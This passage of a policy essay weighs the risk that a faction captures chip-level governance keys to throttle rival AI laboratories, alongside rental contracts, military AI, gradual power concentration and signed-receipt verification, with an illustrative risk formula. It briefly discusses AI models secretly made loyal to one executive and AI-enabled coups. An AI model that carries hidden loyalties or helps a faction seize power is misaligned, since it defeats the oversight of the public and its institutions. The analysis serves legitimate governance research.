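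The two companies later agreed on longer terms. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares SpaceX's filing with Anthropic's October filing. Under two agreements, Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything. Neither side could give notice on the first agreement before January 2027 or on the second before March 2027, so the earliest exits would be in April and at the end of May 2027.

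A competitor's owner can therefore take a large block of compute away from a leading laboratory within about 90 days of giving notice. That is about the same as the three-month interval in the flexHEG proposal, and the owner needs neither keys nor an official's help. The laboratory would have no obvious legal complaint, because it signed the contract.

Money is the main restraint on a compute owner evicting a tenant. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that SpaceX now makes more than half its money from Anthropic and Google. At $3.1 billion a month, evicting Anthropic would cost SpaceX up to $37 billion a year until it found another tenant. An owner who wanted political power might accept the loss, but shareholders and lenders would question it.

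A single cloud provider can also remove only part of a laboratory's compute. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and CoreWeave, and OpenAI uses those three along with Microsoft and Oracle. Several of these providers build competing models, which might give each a reason to put pressure on a laboratory, but they also compete for one another's customers. Cutting off a laboratory completely would require most of its providers to act together, which would draw antitrust scrutiny. The signers of chip rules could affect governed chips at every provider with one decision.

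Older, ungoverned chips give little protection to a laboratory that rents them, because the cloud company can withdraw them as easily as governed ones. A laboratory that rents all its chips could therefore fall further behind than the rivals in the two-fleet example, who owned theirs. Throttling would then be more effective but less necessary, because a government could get a similar result by pressuring half a dozen cloud companies.

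### Laboratories and armed forces

The head of the leading laboratory would have access to the strongest AI without capturing anything, but would need to keep it from others and stop engineers and security staff from objecting. For this reason, Forethought recommends information security that holds even against senior executives. It also expects the number of people who could object to fall as AI takes over their work.

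The main external check on a laboratory is other laboratories, which can examine its models with AI that is nearly as good. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put Google DeepMind's compute at 1.58 million H100-equivalents, too close to OpenAI's to say which was ahead. SpaceX's laboratory was fifth with 615,000, so the largest laboratory had less than three times the compute of the fifth. By comparison, throttling in the two-fleet example takes the faction from equality to a lead of 6.8 to one after two years.

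Chip control would be more dangerous in combination with another route to power, in which an executive secretly makes his AI models loyal to himself. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher when a single project develops frontier AI than when several do, so the executive would benefit if an allied official held his competitors back. Chip rules would let the official do this without the competitors' consent. But the official could also use release approvals to delay them, and there has been a precedent for that since June 2026.

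Control over armed force matters more than either. Aarne and Petrie say in a footnote that in a country with a largely AI-based military, whoever controls those AI systems will control the country. Partial automation can be enough, since past coups have succeeded with a small part of an army.

Rivals' chips would be almost useless against a coup carried out with military AI. An opposition party with a thousand old H100s could use them to draft legal briefs, but not to countermand an order to a drone. Its best protection comes years earlier, when legislators approve budgets and officers write the rules for automated weapons. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that nobody be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

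An AI company can slow a concentration of power by refusing certain uses of its models, but the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that one company's refusal does little when a comparable supplier is available. According to Bove, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the administration has been fighting in court to keep. Conner reports that OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, though that contract may have limits of its own.

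Aarne and Petrie suggest that hardware guarantees about how military AI behaves and who can command it could protect democratic control of the army. A drone's processor might, for example, reject an order that lacked signatures from two separate authorities. The idea is speculative, and whoever could sign updates to the processor could change whose signatures it accepted. If the same people also signed the rules for civilian data centres, a faction could gain both powers by capturing that one group.

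### Concentration without a plan

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, thinks that power could become extremely concentrated without a coup. In an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she described three processes that reinforce one another. Some people will seize power deliberately. Others will gain it because AI makes them rich while everybody else's work loses its value. And people will find it harder to understand what is happening, because events move fast and the AI systems that filter the news may be biased.

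Like the coup report, this argument centres on labour. If AI replaces workers who could refuse to cooperate, an owner can get more labour by spending money to run more copies, so wealth produces power faster than it does now. Governments might also rely on revenue from the AI industry instead of citizens' taxes, much as some governments rely on oil revenue and care little about what their people want.

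Hadshar imagines a United States that still holds elections, but where a few people choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems. The candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts, and voters accept this because they are getting richer. A small group decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what most people believe.

Hadshar accepts that the best argument against her view is that nearly everybody, including many of today's elites, would lose from extreme concentration of power, so they should unite to prevent it. She answers that institutions may react too slowly, people may mistake a permanent shift for ordinary corruption, other crises may distract them, and economic growth may make many potential opponents rich enough not to care. These reasons are plausible, but her argument still depends on AI replacing nearly all human work. She says that if AI stopped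 at its present level, she would worry about moderate concentration but not the extreme kind.

The market is already moving some way toward concentrated control of AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used between 15 and 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20 per cent and grew a third faster each year than the industry as a whole, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and growth would probably slow before then. If it did happen, the managers of two companies would control most of the world's AI compute without anyone needing to break a law or capture an agency.

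Ungoverned chips would give people some protection against this kind of concentration. A journalist could run a good open-weight model on them to check claims she would otherwise have to take on trust. But the chips would not improve the bargaining power of workers whose labour nobody needed. Hadshar's remedies include spreading compute more widely and ensuring that legislators, judges and investigative journalists have access to frontier AI, and throttling would work against both.

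She also warns that measures against one kind of power grab may only shift the danger from one actor to another. For example, a chip rule that stops a laboratory's chief executive from secretly training a disloyal model reduces the danger from him but increases the danger from the signers.

### Estimating the added risk

A simple formula separates what chip control adds from what a faction could do anyway:

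added risk = chance of capture × (chance of a decisive advantage with chip control − chance without it)

All three chances have to cover the same period, say the first ten years of the rules. The two in the brackets apply to the faction that has managed to capture them. Suppose the chance of capture is 2 per cent, and that such a faction would gain a decisive advantage 10 per cent of the time with chip control and 7 per cent of the time without it. These figures are purely illustrative. The added risk is then

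0.02 × (0.10 − 0.07) = 0.0006,

or 6 in 10,000. The same faction would have posed a risk of 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014 without chip rules, so the rules would raise the total from 14 to 20 in 10,000.

The next table varies one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The ranges are guesses too.

| Input varied | Added risk at the lower value | Added risk at the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of capture, from 0.005 to 0.10 | 0.00015 | 0.0030 |
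| Chance of decisive advantage with chip control, from 0.08 to 0.30 | 0.0002 | 0.0046 |
| Chance of decisive advantage without it, from 0.01 to 0.09 | 0.0018 | 0.0002 |

The added risk depends most on the chance of a decisive advantage with chip control. Doubling that chance from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the added risk more than fourfold, while doubling the chance of capture only doubles it. Small errors matter a good deal because the formula subtracts two similar numbers, the chances of a decisive advantage with and without chip control. Someone who puts these at 0.10 and 0.09 will find a third of the added risk found by someone who puts them at 0.10 and 0.07, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

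Most mistakes with the third input, the faction's chance of seizing decisive power without the keys, will exaggerate the danger. A faction that can direct the signers and keep the courts from intervening probably has influence over the Commerce Department, which in June needed one letter to take a company's best models off the market. Its chance without the keys is therefore probably higher than an ordinary political group's, which might be 0.1 per cent. Using the ordinary group's figure would give 0.02 × (0.10 − 0.001), or about 20 in 10,000, more than three times the first answer.

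The formula also treats all factions that might capture the rules as alike. Suppose entrenched factions have a 1.5 per cent chance of capturing them, and control raises their chance of a decisive advantage from 9 to 10 per cent. They add 1.5 in 10,000 to the overall risk. Suppose opportunists, who would never have tried without such an easy target, have only a 0.5 per cent chance of capture, but control raises their chance of a decisive advantage from 1 to 5 per cent. They add 2 in 10,000. On these figures, the less likely kind of capture adds more risk. This is a reason to make the rules hard to capture quickly or by a small group, even if no safeguard could stop a determined president.

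### Verification as a check on concentration

Chips that issue signed receipts proving how their owners use them might also make concentration of power less likely. Someone who secretly trained a much stronger model than anyone else's would have a head start that nobody else could prepare for. An auditor could add up the receipts from every chip to confirm that no training run had exceeded its declared size, and owners would have to explain any chip that produced no receipts.

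Aarne and Petrie propose such checks between states. They suggest limiting training compute, the amount of data or model size so that no state gets too far ahead, and requiring leading developers to share access to their models. The domestic version would let laboratories prove to one another, and to courts and legislators, that none of them was running an oversized project. Forethought asks developers to share information about how they use compute, and signed receipts would make that information harder to fake.

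Verification alone cannot shut down anyone's chips, and Aarne and Petrie add that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an unlawful demand. Within one country, a court could punish an unjustified refusal, as long as the government obeyed the court.

Old chips weaken the check just as they weaken throttling. They don't sign receipts, so for the first two or three years verification would also need the census and inspections that Aarne and Petrie propose for ungoverned chips. Owners might also report governed chips as lost and use them in secret, which Aarne and Petrie consider a serious weakness of verification between states. A domestic company could believably report losing a few hundred chips, but it would have to explain a loss of 100,000 to its insurers.

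Even if receipts proved that nobody had exceeded a training limit, one side could still be ahead. Methods keep improving, and Aarne and Petrie note that a side with more total compute could spend it on running AI researchers instead of on one large training run. The receipts also would not show whom a model obeyed. An auditor would need figures for inference as well as training, and some way to test the model itself.

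The most dangerous secret project might belong to the faction, so verification would have to cover government data centres, and at least some auditors would have to answer to someone other than the president. Otherwise the faction would learn from the receipts how much compute its rivals were using, while the rivals would learn nothing. Aarne and Petrie also mention concentrating all frontier development in a shared international project and using the chips to confirm that nobody was competing with it. Hadshar is sceptical of a single central project and prefers several competing developers under a common governing body. Verification could support either arrangement.

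The same calculation can include the benefit of verification. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody gains decisive power through a secret project, and that verification would prevent a tenth of those cases. The rules would then remove a risk of 10 in 10,000 and add one of 6 in 10,000, a net reduction. If that chance were only 0.2 per cent, they would remove 2 in 10,000 and still add 6. At a 1 per cent chance, verification would have to prevent more than 6 per cent of those cases for the rules to reduce the total risk.

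A country could try to get the benefit without the danger by building chips that sign receipts but cannot block anything, and that keep working if the owner ignores an update. Nobody could throttle these chips by withholding permission, but owners could also refuse security fixes, so a flaw that let them forge receipts might survive for years in the chips of owners with the most to hide.

### The case for ranking chip capture high

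Competition limits the danger of every other route. A laboratory with a secretly disloyal model could be caught by auditors whose own AI is nearly as good. If a compute provider cuts off an AI company, other providers may take it on. A government that bans the sale of one model doesn't stop the company from running its chips or training its next model. Control of the chip rules would weaken all these checks at once, and each new generation of chips would weaken them further. After three years, the faction in the two-fleet example has more than 17 times its rivals' compute, and nobody in the industry today has a lead close to that.

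Chip control would also work on rivals who refused to cooperate. The June letter succeeded because Anthropic obeyed it, but a company that thought it was facing a coup might not comply. Signers could stop that company's chips by letting its licences lapse.

The speed of events in 2026 is a reason to expect abuse. The president signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models on 2 June, and ten days later his Commerce Department forced a company to withdraw two models. Heath thinks that this administration increasingly organises its power around control of crucial points in economic and information networks, to "reward allies, punish enemies, and set rules". A licence that every advanced chip needed would be an unusually valuable point of that kind. Even if a later congress repealed the law, data centres would still hold millions of chips that could accept a new ruleset, and the next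 faction could use them.

### The case for ranking it low

The chip rules don't exist, and no government could enforce them widely for several years. A faction that wanted to use AI to take power in 2027 or 2028 would have to use other means, and one that already exists worked within hours in June. Most of the companies the faction might want to weaken rent their compute from a handful of providers, which depend on the government for contracts, permits and export licences.

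Holding the chip-signing keys would not give a faction an army or a favourable court. It would still need people to enforce an illegal decision, and those people could shut down a data centre without the keys by cutting its power. Small rivals would also still have their old, ungoverned machines. Chip control would therefore decide the outcome only for a fairly narrow set of factions, those strong enough to capture the signers and hold off the courts for a few months but too weak to succeed by other means.

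A guaranteed minimum of computing, and a renewal key held by a court or a state government, would narrow the set further. Legislators can require both before the first governed chip leaves the factory, which is much easier than removing powers a president already uses.

On the illustrative figures, the routes that exist today account for 14 of the 20 in 10,000, and measures against them would reduce the danger whether or not anybody built the chips. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict an AI model only temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. The same law could cover refusals to renew a chip's licence,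 if chips ever need one.
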